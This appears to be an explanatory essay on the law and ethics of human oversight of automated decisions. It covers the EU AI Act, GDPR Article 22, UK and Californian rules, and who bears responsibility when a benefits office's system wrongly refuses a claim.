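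Operators must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months may be too short for the benefits office, because if a claimant's appeal reaches a court after eight months, the office will want to show what the caseworker saw and when she opened the file.

Article 26 otherwise leaves operators free to organise their own staff. It sets no limit on how many drafts a caseworker may handle in a day and no minimum time for each. In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) criticise the Act for such gaps, particularly the lack of rules on how an organisation should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

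Articles 14 and 26 are not yet binding. The rules for high-risk uses such as benefits, recruitment and credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, whose text the European Parliament (2026) adopted on 16 June, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for these uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows a separate deadline in August 2030 for systems that are intended for public authorities and were already in use before the rules began to apply. A benefits office that introduced its system in 2026 may therefore have until 2030 to comply, unless a significant change to the system's design makes the duties apply sooner.

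### Standards and guidance in draft

Technical standards are supposed to turn terms such as "effectively oversee" into specific requirements. Once the EU has recognised a standard under the Act, a developer that follows it has its system presumed compliant. The standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards institute DIN published it on 7 August 2026 for comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN says the draft covers all sectors and is meant mainly for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service. It may therefore offer less guidance to a benefits office that buys a finished system than to the system's developer.

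The final version could follow quickly. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies will let AI Act standards skip the formal vote if the vote at the end of the public comment period is positive. A separate international document, ISO/IEC 42105, will offer guidance on human oversight. It was also a draft when DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) invited comments until February 2026.

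The Commission's own guidelines are also incomplete. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the May 2026 draft covers only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on how to comply is to follow. Until these documents are final, an operator preparing for December 2027 has to work mostly from the wording of the Act.

### When a decision counts as solely automated

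Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has such effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

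The benefits office can hardly use the exceptions for contract or consent, because claimants have no contract with it and people who need money for rent can't freely refuse consent. It would need a law that allows fully automatic decisions. Germany has one for social benefits, which applies if there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case.

Article 22 applies to the office only if the decision is *solely* automated. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities said that a token human check isn't enough. The person checking must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The decision therefore still counts as solely automated if a caseworker signs whatever the system drafts.

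The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21, *SCHUFA*. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how the agency had arrived at the score, it told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the woman would have had no protection, because SCHUFA could deny making a decision and the bank, which hadn't calculated the score, could not explain it.

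Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can be automated in the sense of Article 22 even if the person responsible for it has real power to decide otherwise, because the test is how decisive the earlier automated step was. An operator can therefore train its staff, tell them about automation bias and meet every requirement of the AI Act, and still make decisions that Article 22 prohibits. They add that SCHUFA's scoring is probably too simple to count as an AI system under the Act, so Article 22 can apply to software that the AI Act doesn't cover.

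It is less certain how the judgment applies to the benefits office. The Court wanted to close a gap between two organisations, whereas here one authority both runs the system and signs the decision. The Court also didn't say how often a person must decide differently from the system. In *SCHUFA*, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, but, as with the Spanish police, a high rate of agreement alone doesn't prove that nobody checked. It would be more informative to know whether caseworkers look at evidence of their own and change the result when that evidence justifies it.

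Article 22 also affects routing. If caseworkers check only the 2,000 least certain drafts, the other 8,000 decisions are solely automated, however accurate they are. The office needs a law that allows this, or it has to have a caseworker review every case, even though full review left slightly more errors than routing did.

In February 2025, after *SCHUFA*, the Court held in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to their data. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear, among other things, that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This change would help lenders more than benefits offices. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments of July 2026, which left the GDPR unchanged.

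### The United Kingdom and California

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone who applies the test has to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

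British law also treats such decisions more leniently than EU law. An organisation may generally make significant decisions without human involvement if it informs the people affected, lets them put their case, and gives them a way to contest the decision and have a person intervene. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information. A British benefits office might therefore be able to send the 8,000 confident drafts unread, but it probably couldn't do the same with decisions on disability benefits unless a law allowed it.

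In California, the state's privacy agency has issued regulations on automated decision-making technology. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on it. The regulations apply to companies, so a public benefits office is outside their scope, but a large private employer that uses a similar system to select job applicants would be covered. Technology counts as automated decision-making if it replaces human decisions or substantially replaces them, which means that the business uses its output without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who

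- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any of these is missing, the business has to notify people in advance, explain on request how it used the technology, and in many cases let them opt out. A business can avoid these duties by assigning a qualified reviewer, so it has a strong incentive to claim that it has one.

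### Four conditions in common

Despite their different consequences, these rules require much the same of the person who checks:

| | AI Act | Guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To override or reverse the output | To change the decision | To make or change the decision |
| Competence | Competence and training | Competence to change the decision | Ability to interpret and use the output |
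| Information | The system's capacities and limitations | All relevant data | The output and other relevant information |
| Time | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

None of the three specifies an amount of time, but a person needs time to analyse a file. The fourth condition is explicit in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. The report explains how oversight works in practice and expressly offers no legal interpretation. It recommends giving reviewers appropriate and sufficient time, which depends on the task. A reviewer can confirm at a glance that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence.

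The EDPS adopts the account of effective oversight that also came up in the grading workshops. Under this account, reviewers need knowledge, the power to intervene and *fitting intentions*, meaning that they really try to reduce the risks to the people affected. Two of the report's examples show how an organisation can undermine these conditions while complying on paper.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to change the result but in practice lacked the authority to do so. They had too much work, little training and no clear guidance on when to make changes, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared questions from their superiors. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and sent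 out debt notices. Employees were supposed to review the notices and had the authority to do so, but their targets rewarded them for the number they processed and gave them no reason to use that authority. Many notices went out without proper review.

The report also proposes a "presumption of automation by default". If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the operator should treat the system as if it were making the decisions alone, and set up oversight accordingly. This would reverse the usual assumption that a signature shows a person made the decision.

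### A caseworker with 40 seconds per case

Suppose the benefits office gives its caseworkers an average of 40 seconds per draft. One caseworker has ten years of experience, has completed a course on the system and can change any draft with one click. She can open the claimant's file with one more click. On paper, she has authority, competence and information.

But the full check takes eight minutes, and in 40 seconds she can read only about a third of the draft. She therefore cannot consider all the relevant data, even though she has access to the file. The shorter check appeals to the office because it saves almost 37,000 euros a month. At 40 seconds each, 10,000 drafts take 111 hours of staff time a month, compared with 1,333 hours for full checks.

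In the EU, her decisions would very probably count as solely automated. Unless a law authorised them, refusals would breach Article 22 despite the signature. In the United Kingdom, her review would probably not count as meaningful human involvement, much like that of the manager who clicks to reject the lowest-scoring applicants, so the office would owe claimants the safeguards for automated decisions. A Californian employer that screened job applicants in the same way would fail the second of the three conditions, because its reviewer would not analyse the other relevant information. Under the AI Act, a caseworker without enough time arguably lacks the "necessary support", but the wording is open to dispute.

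The office might reply that some claims need only a few seconds. Forty seconds may be plenty if a benefit depends only on a date of birth and an address. The office may also be averaging 40 seconds by spending ten seconds on each of 8,000 simple drafts and 160 seconds on each of the other 2,000. That is a better use of the time, but 160 seconds is still only a third of a full check, and ten seconds would have to be enough for the particular decision in each simple draft.

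With the same 111 hours, the office could instead give 833 drafts the full eight minutes each, choosing the refusals that would do the most harm if wrong. It could openly treat the remaining decisions as automated, with a legal basis and a right to have a person reconsider them. If no law permits that, the office has to pay for more time, because retraining the caseworker or giving her a higher title won't solve the problem.

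The office's own records would be the most useful evidence in a dispute. If the log shows 90 approvals an hour, most of them made without opening a document, it is hard to believe the claim that someone examined each case.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

The legal conditions all concern the reviewer's position, and a reviewer can meet every one of them and still miss most errors. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies expect, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. An authority can adopt a dubious algorithm because a person will check it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

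Suppose a developer offers the office a system that gets 10% of claims wrong. Caseworkers on their own get 6% wrong, so nobody would let the system decide alone. If the office has caseworkers approve the system's drafts, and they catch 40% of the errors but spoil 1% of the correct drafts, 6.9% of the final results are wrong, which is worse than when caseworkers decided on their own. This can happen even if all the caseworkers have the authority, competence, information and time that the law requires.

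Green proposes to shift the burden of proof to authorities that want to use algorithms. An authority would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the authority could adopt the system only after democratic approval. The EDPS agrees with part of Green's criticism. It warns against using oversight as a safety net for defective systems and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which in some cases recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. According to the EDPS report, the developer relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many lacked the time to challenge the system or did not understand it well enough.

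Defenders of the AI Act can fairly answer the charge that it excuses faulty systems, because it doesn't allow human oversight to replace a sound system. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain once those requirements are met. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure, so a developer may be tempted to count on the reviewer when deciding what level is appropriate.

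Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that overseers may rely too much on a system or lack time and knowledge, but still consider the additional safeguard preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. They also give two reasons for human oversight that don't depend on how many errors the overseer catches: a person, unlike a machine, can be held responsible, and a person can show empathy. In their example, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks and learns of an undiagnosed illness or siblings to look after at home, which a fixed standard would ignore. A caseworker who phones a claimant may learn something similar. Empathy is a good argument for giving people access to a person who can listen, but it does little to justify review by a caseworker who never speaks to anyone and signs 90 drafts an hour.

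Green's proposal has the same weakness as compulsory trials before release, so the authority would have to keep testing its caseworkers afterwards. This is feasible because seeding errors and checking random samples cost a benefits office far less than full review. The experiments with planted errors don't show that human reviewers are useless, since reviewers who catch only a modest share of errors can still be worth having if they spoil few correct outputs. This evidence supports Green's demand for proof more strongly than it supports giving up human oversight. A law could combine mandatory tests with the claimant's right to a person's attention.

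### Is it enough to be aware of automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier concentrate on the second of the five abilities in Article 14, remaining aware of automation bias. They believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Their main criticism is that the duty falls only on the developer. The developer designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the operator determines the workload, training and working environment, which also affect how readily people accept an output. In the benefits office, the developer could display a warning on every draft, and the office could still allow only 40 seconds to read each one.

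Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that developers will treat the duty as a mere notification requirement, which they could meet with a sentence in the manual such as "Users may rely too much on the system". They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a measure that leaves people's behaviour unchanged is not effective. They argue that the operator has a duty too, since the "competence, training and authority" in Article 26 should include what staff need to know about automation bias.

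Even on this stricter reading, a breach would be hard to prove. A single wrong decision is rarely enough to show automation bias, because the caseworker might have made the same mistake without the draft. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers were told and check the times of their decisions for signs of inattention.

Often it isn't clear what the right decision would have been. Suppose a hiring system's developer counts a result as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by this measure. But the reviewer has to follow EU discrimination law, which depends more on context than on fixed percentages, and she may reach a different conclusion. If she lets the result stand, nobody can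 tell from the figures alone whether she used her judgement or simply trusted the system.

Another gap is that Article 14 doesn't cover every system in the sensitive fields. A system can fall outside the high-risk category if, for example, it only looks for unusual patterns in decisions that people have already made and isn't meant to influence them without proper human review. A tool that flags possible errors after a caseworker has decided might qualify, provided that it does not profile claimants. The developer decides whether its own system is exempt. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to such a tool as well, and suggest that developers should have to check their safeguards against automation bias before they claim the exemption.

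Laux and Ruschemeier themselves set out a defence of the weak wording on awareness. Researchers don't yet know enough about what causes automation bias in each setting, or how it interacts with the opposite tendency to distrust algorithms. A developer under pressure to reduce automation bias might design the system to provoke doubt, and reviewers would then wrongly change correct outputs more often. At the benefits office's error rate, this could easily introduce more errors than it prevents.

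Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including other biases, instead of the Act containing a fixed list of measures. Developers, and ideally operators, would have to keep their knowledge up to date. Such a clause would fit naturally in the draft standard on human oversight. It would not give an office exact instructions, since trials of warnings and explanations have produced few remedies that work reliably. The most dependable method would be to test each arrangement with the people who use it, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require such costly testing for every high-risk system.

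## Dividing responsibility between developer, operator, user and reviewer

Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses a mother's claim. The developer's system drafted the refusal, the office chose to use the system, and a caseworker signed the decision. All three can truthfully say that somebody else could have prevented the error. The legal conditions for a meaningful check don't determine who should answer for the result. People disagree about this partly because they use the word "responsible" for at least four different things.

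### Four meanings of responsibility

Being responsible for a result can mean

- having a task, such as comparing the income in a draft with the payslip
- having to explain the result to the people it affects
- deserving blame for it
- having to compensate for the harm.

Different kinds of responsibility for a single refused claim can fall on four parties. The caseworker was supposed to check the income. The office has to explain the decision, because the claimant has dealt with nobody else. An engineer at the developer may be to blame for knowing that the system misread certain payslips and saying nothing. An insurer may have to pay, although it had nothing to do with the case.

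Constantino (2025) notes in *Accountable AI* that legal scholars use "accountability" to mean responsibility, answerability or liability, while ethicists use it to mean a moral duty to give an account of one's actions. The AI Act does not define the term. People who agree on the facts can therefore still disagree about who is accountable.

Another difference between compensation and blame is that only compensation divides into shares. If a family has lost 2,000 euros, every euro the developer pays is one the office doesn't have to. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines moral responsibility so that both the person who oversees a system and the organisation that uses it can be responsible for the same risk. Proving the office at fault does not automatically clear the caseworker, or vice versa.

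### The arguments for each party

The argument for blaming the reviewer is that she was the last person who could have stopped the error, and she chose to approve it. The developer and the office's managers never looked at this claim, but she did, and she signed the decision. Her signature would mean little if nobody expected her to answer for it. People who expect to have to justify a decision may also check it more carefully. Sterz and colleagues warn that requiring justification can backfire, because a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may approve an output she knows is wrong when she can't explain her doubts well.

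But the last person to check a draft does not necessarily have the most control over the result. Each of the office's 25 caseworkers handles 400 drafts a month, of which 16 are wrong. An average caseworker catches 60% of these errors, so she misses about six a month even if she works exactly as the office expects. She may be to blame for some of the six, but the office knew roughly how many errors would get through when it chose this arrangement.

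Much of the argument for holding a benefits office responsible as the operator is that it chose to use the system for claims, sets the pace of work and keeps the savings. It can also add staff, send the riskiest refusals to a second reader or stop using the system, none of which a caseworker can do. The savings are a particularly good reason to make the office pay compensation, because otherwise it would gain from faster decisions while a few unlucky families bore the losses. They are a weaker reason to blame it, since an office that tested the system, gave its staff enough time and acted on complaints may still owe a family money without having done anything wrong. The office can also guard only against weaknesses it can discover, which depends partly on what the developer tells it.

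The developer knows how the system works and can change it. If the system misreads a payslip code, one correction by the developer prevents the error in every office that uses the product. Without that correction, caseworkers have to catch the same error again and again. Constantino argues that accountability requires the developer to supply a working system that people can oversee, and the organisation using it to oversee it and report malfunctions. He also warns against describing AI systems as fully autonomous, because this helps both parties shift responsibility to a machine that cannot legally bear it. But the developer doesn't see individual claims, may not hear that a large local employer has closed, and can't stop the office from allowing only 40 seconds per draft.

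When the user and the reviewer are different people, the user can be at fault independently of the reviewer. For example, a clerk who uploads the wrong claimant's payslip, or uses the system for a type of benefit it was never meant for, causes an error that the reviewer may have no reason to suspect.

Finally, all of them may be jointly responsible because the result has no single author. The refusal would not have gone out if the developer had fixed the weakness, if the office had allowed more time or if the caseworker had read the file. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that no individual seems responsible for what it does. Joint responsibility is often the most accurate description of what happened, but it is a poor way to assign the task of preventing errors, because each person can assume that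 somebody else will do it.

Dividing responsibility becomes more useful when the parties are responsible for different things. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate four stages. The model's owner is responsible for the accuracy and fairness of its predictions, and whoever sets the system's objective is responsible for the grounds of its recommendations. The person who adopts a recommendation and whoever delegated that authority are responsible for whether the adoption involved any judgement. The organisation is responsible for whether it was entitled to act and can undo the action. In their example, a lender's AI agent proposes about 300 measures a day, such as freezing a borrower's account, and one person reviews them all, which gives her about 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. They argue that the lender is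 still accountable for wrongly frozen accounts, because oversight is a control that the lender has to provide and the reviewer's approval doesn't transfer that accountability.

A reviewer who approved a freeze without looking can still deserve blame, even if the lender keeps its full duty to explain and compensate. Benefits claimants should normally be able to seek an explanation and compensation from the benefits office, whatever went wrong inside it, because they cannot be expected to investigate. Deciding who is to blame requires a closer look at what each party knew and could do.

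### When it is fair to blame a reviewer

The account of effective oversight that the EDPS adopted comes from Sterz and colleagues. It has four conditions:

- *causal power*: the reviewer can change the result
- *epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what she can do about it
- *self-control*: she can decide on a course of action and carry it out
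- *fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risks, as her role requires.

Only the first three are conditions for moral responsibility. The fourth makes a responsible reviewer effective, so bad intentions do not excuse anyone from blame. In one of the paper's examples, a racist who oversees a university's admission system changes results in which people of colour rank highly. His oversight is ineffective, but he is fully responsible for the harm.

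A reviewer lacks causal power if her options only appear to make a difference. Sterz and colleagues call these *pseudo-options* and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. A real but unattractive option, such as an expensive halt to a production line, still counts. A caseworker has a pseudo-option if the software discards her changes. If she has to fill in a two-page form before making a change, she has a real option that her employer has made unpleasant, which reduces her blame but doesn't remove it. Lack of time mostly damages epistemic access, since a reviewer can't learn what is in a document she has no time to open. Exhaustion and monotony damage self-control. These conditions all come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the task.

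Two further questions are needed before anyone blames a caseworker. The first is whether her ignorance was her own doing. Someone who didn't open the employer's letter did not know what it contained, but if she had the time and a reason to open it, this is no excuse. Likewise, a reviewer who arrives drunk lacks self-control and is to blame for that. It also has to be clear that she fell short of what her job could reasonably demand. A caseworker can meet all the conditions, spend eight careful minutes on a draft and still overlook something difficult. She was responsible for the check, but she made the kind of mistake that any competent colleague sometimes makes. (Sterz and colleagues also warn against treating their definition as a blueprint for the law.)

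Reviewers' own sense of responsibility is an unreliable guide to dividing it. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos of a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all those on offer. A simulated AI system blocked unsuitable actions, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one of the six possible actions. Participants with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than those in the other groups, but they did not hold the developer more responsible.

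Participants felt about as responsible with two options as with six. In the last situation before the questions about responsibility, every action led to a crash. Participants who had a choice still felt more responsible than those who had none, even though no choice could have prevented that crash. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices. The benefits office could do this with a "reconsider" button that produces the same draft again. The participants were laypeople in a simulation, and the researchers did not ask about the operator's responsibility. Still, the result is a reason to examine what reviewers could actually do instead of asking them whether they feel responsible.

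### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in this case the person's taking the blame protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a reliable speed, the autopilot could not work, and the aircraft switched to a mode in which the pilots had control but lacked the usual protection against a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. Neither pilot could feel through the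 controls what the other was doing. As the nose rose further, the angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

Official investigators named several causes, including the design of the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training, while American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus, the manufacturer, had already recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus planes, where pilots mainly monitor the systems, so they had little practice flying by hand.

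Elish attributes the pattern to regulation as well as press coverage. Under American aviation law, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation, however much of the flight the computer controls. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is by definition the only part of the system that can have failed. A software contract can put a caseworker in the same position. If it states that "a qualified person must verify every output", any wrong decision that reaches a claimant counts as the caseworker's failure to verify, and the product counts as having worked as specified.

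The concept is easy to overuse. Elish writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, so they were not helpless. She also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. She studies how the public, mainly in the United States, perceives blame, and her cases don't show how often people at the end of a chain receive too much blame.

The Therac-25, a radiation machine, is a counterexample. In the mid-1980s, a software error caused it to give patients massive overdoses. The screen showed that the dose had not been delivered, so technicians repeated it, but the blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not detect the malfunction except through patients who reported pain, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already established the cause. When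 an accident is in the news the next day, the easiest person to find is the one whose name is on the decision. An office that has just discovered a serious error would therefore do well to secure the records of the system, the workload and the check before commenting on its caseworker.

### Does learning software leave a responsibility gap?

Elish describes cases where the wrong person is blamed. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody can rightly be blamed. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. This principle works well for ordinary machines, because the user can learn from the manual how the machine will behave, which transfers control from the manufacturer to the user. If someone burns down his house with a candle,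 he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the people who run the building could have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. If neither had enough control, it would be unjust to blame either. Society will not give up such machines, so it faces a growing *responsibility gap*. According to *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his point is that the less people can control or intervene in a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

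One reply is that there is no gap, because people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict each instance of harm. Nobody at the benefits office can say which of next month's drafts will be wrong, but everyone knows that about 400 will be. Whoever deploys the system knowing this has chosen that risk. Matthias anticipates this reply and rejects it because a statistical figure is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but requiring such a guarantee sets the standard for responsibility too high. A haulage company can't predict which of its lorries will have an accident, and we still expect it to maintain the brakes. The reply only works for risks that somebody could reasonably have discovered, so a new kind of error that no test would have revealed may be nobody's fault.

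The gap is also narrower for the office's system than for the lift. If the system's settings stay fixed between updates, the developer can test each version before it goes into use. If a supplier changes the underlying model without notice, someone still decided to make that change, and someone else agreed to a contract that permits it.

Another obvious solution is to have an expert check every output and accept responsibility for it. Matthias dismisses this in a footnote. Using the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas without a pathologist, he argues that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert beside it. This doesn't follow for the benefits office, where fully checking a draft takes eight minutes, while deciding the claim from scratch takes 40 minutes of staff time and costs 20 euros. A system can therefore be well worth having even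 with an expert beside it. But the expert can only take responsibility for what she can discover in those eight minutes. If the office cuts the check to 40 seconds, the responsibility gap remains and her signature makes it harder to see.

The parties can also agree in advance who will answer for errors, which works well for three of the four kinds of responsibility. A contract can require the developer to test the system, the office to explain decisions and an insurer to cover the cost of certain errors. Matthias mentions that society already uses taxation and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A contract cannot assign the fourth kind, blame, because signing one does not make a person deserve it. A caseworker may sign a statement that she is responsible for every error in her decisions, but if the developer concealed the cause of an error, she did nothing wrong.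 Some errors will be nobody's fault, but an advance agreement can still secure the money and explanation that the family needs.

### Clear blame and clear explanations

Greater human involvement seems like an obvious way to make responsibility clearer. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that it can have the opposite effect. They borrow the idea of an *oracle machine* from the theory of computation, a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. In this case, the outside source is a person. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. This gives three main arrangements:

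| Arrangement | Real questions to the person | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only let the process run or stop it | The caseworker can release a draft or block it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The caseworker decides what the final result will be |
| Involved interaction | Several, with no fixed limit | The system consults the caseworker repeatedly as it works |

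The first two make it easy to see what the person did but leave much of the machine's work hidden. In an involved interaction, each question reveals something about what the system is doing, which makes it easier to explain how a result came about. But the contributions of person and machine also become entangled, which makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused the failure. Chiodo and colleagues say this trade-off between explaining a failure and assigning legal responsibility for it is unavoidable.

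Suppose a caseworker answers 12 yes-or-no questions from the system while it drafts a decision, and the result is a wrongful refusal. The log records every question and answer, but not which answer mattered. The office can run the claim again 12 times, changing one answer each time. If the refusal turns into an approval when the third answer changes, that answer was decisive. If no single answer was decisive, the office can try changing each of the 66 possible pairs. These tests require a stored copy of the version that was used, and they may be inconclusive if the output varies from run to run. The trade-off is real, but calling it unavoidable seems too strong, because good records and some extra work can reduce it.

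Responsibility can also look clearer than it is. A single signature at the end shows who approved the refusal, but not whether that person could have detected the error. Chiodo and colleagues share this concern and want to prevent companies from using the reviewer as a scapegoat. They discuss the 2018 accident in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking down for about six seconds and was allegedly watching her phone. The system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying her, and it warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver's inattention and the company's design were both serious failings, and neither excuses the other.

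For compensation, Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about workers who developed a deadly cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove which exposure had caused the disease, so the court made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. This would be hard to copy for AI errors because a hidden software weakness, a short deadline and an unread letter can't be measured in a common unit, as asbestos exposure can. It is easier to agree, before any harm has occurred, on who has to prevent which error.

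### A responsibility table

Before the benefits office puts the system into use, it can list the kinds of error it expects and ask four questions about each. Who could foresee it? Who could see it in an actual case? Who could prevent it? And who could repair the damage? The answers might look like this:

| Kind of error | Foresee | See | Prevent | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Developer, from its tests | Reviewer, by looking for the source | Developer, with links to sources; operator, with enough time for checks | Operator |
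| Fact in the file but missing from the draft | Developer and operator | Reviewer, if she searches the file | Developer, through better drafts; operator, through the order of work | Operator |
| Fact in no record | Operator | Claimant | Operator, by asking before it refuses | Operator, once the claimant reports it |
| Claims unlike the training data | Developer in general; operator for local changes | Operator's staff who follow errors across all claims | Operator, by having people decide such claims | Developer corrects the system; operator reopens decisions |
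| More errors for one group | Developer and operator | Whoever sorts results by group | Developer, by testing for it; operator, by checking that group's claims | Developer corrects the system; operator reopens decisions |
| Wrong target | Developer and operator's management | An auditor or adviser who compares results with the law | Developer and operator's management, before use | Developer corrects the system; operator reopens decisions |

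The reviewer appears in only two of the six rows. In the other four, a rule making her responsible for every final result would put her in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for failures she had little control over.

The table assigns tasks on the principle that whoever can prevent an error with reasonable effort should do so. Where two parties can, each needs a separate task. The table also gives a first indication of blame, because it is hard to blame someone who could neither foresee nor notice an error. The office needs to add names or job titles, since "operator" may mean a team leader, an IT department or a minister. For each entry, it should also note which record would later show whether that person did the task, such as a test report, a staffing plan or the log of opened documents.

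The main danger is that the office fills in the table alone and assigns everything to its caseworkers. An entry should therefore count only if the party named in it has agreed and has the necessary power, information and time. The office can also test some entries. If caseworkers catch only four of 20 seeded omissions, as in the earlier example, the "reviewer" in the second row is missing most omissions, and the office has to change either the check or the entry. To find missing rows, the office can consider the five places where Chiodo and colleagues look for failures: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws.

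Correcting errors deserves as much attention as preventing them. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, as Constantino describes it, people who could not prove that an automated calculation was wrong ended up with a debt. The people with the least information about the government's errors therefore had to correct them. In the benefits office, the operator should be able to restore a payment as soon as there is plausible doubt and investigate afterwards.

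### One wrongful refusal in three versions

A claimant loses her job and receives a single severance payment. The system counts it as regular monthly income and drafts a refusal, which a caseworker signs. By the time the office corrects the mistake, the claimant has lost 2,000 euros through debt and late rent. The harm is the same in all three versions, but what the parties knew and did differs.

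In the first version, the developer hid a known weakness. Its tests had shown that the system misreads severance pay in 30% of cases, but it claimed in the manual that the system handles "all common types of income". The payslip lists the payment under an obscure code, and the file contains nothing else. The caseworker spends eight minutes on the draft and finds that the amount matches the payslip. She has the power to change the result and full self-control, but no reason to look up the code. The people at the developer who withheld the test result are to blame. Even Matthias, who doubts that manufacturers can be responsible for what a learning machine does, accepts that they may be responsible if they do not properly disclose the dangers of using it.

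How far the office shares the blame depends on how long it has used the system. If 20 claims a month include severance pay, about six of the month's 10,000 drafts contain this error. The office's monthly random sample of 600 drafts has about a 70% chance of containing none of them, so after one month the office has a good excuse for missing the error. After a year, the chance that every sample has missed it is about 1%. An office that never took samples can't claim that the error was impossible to find.

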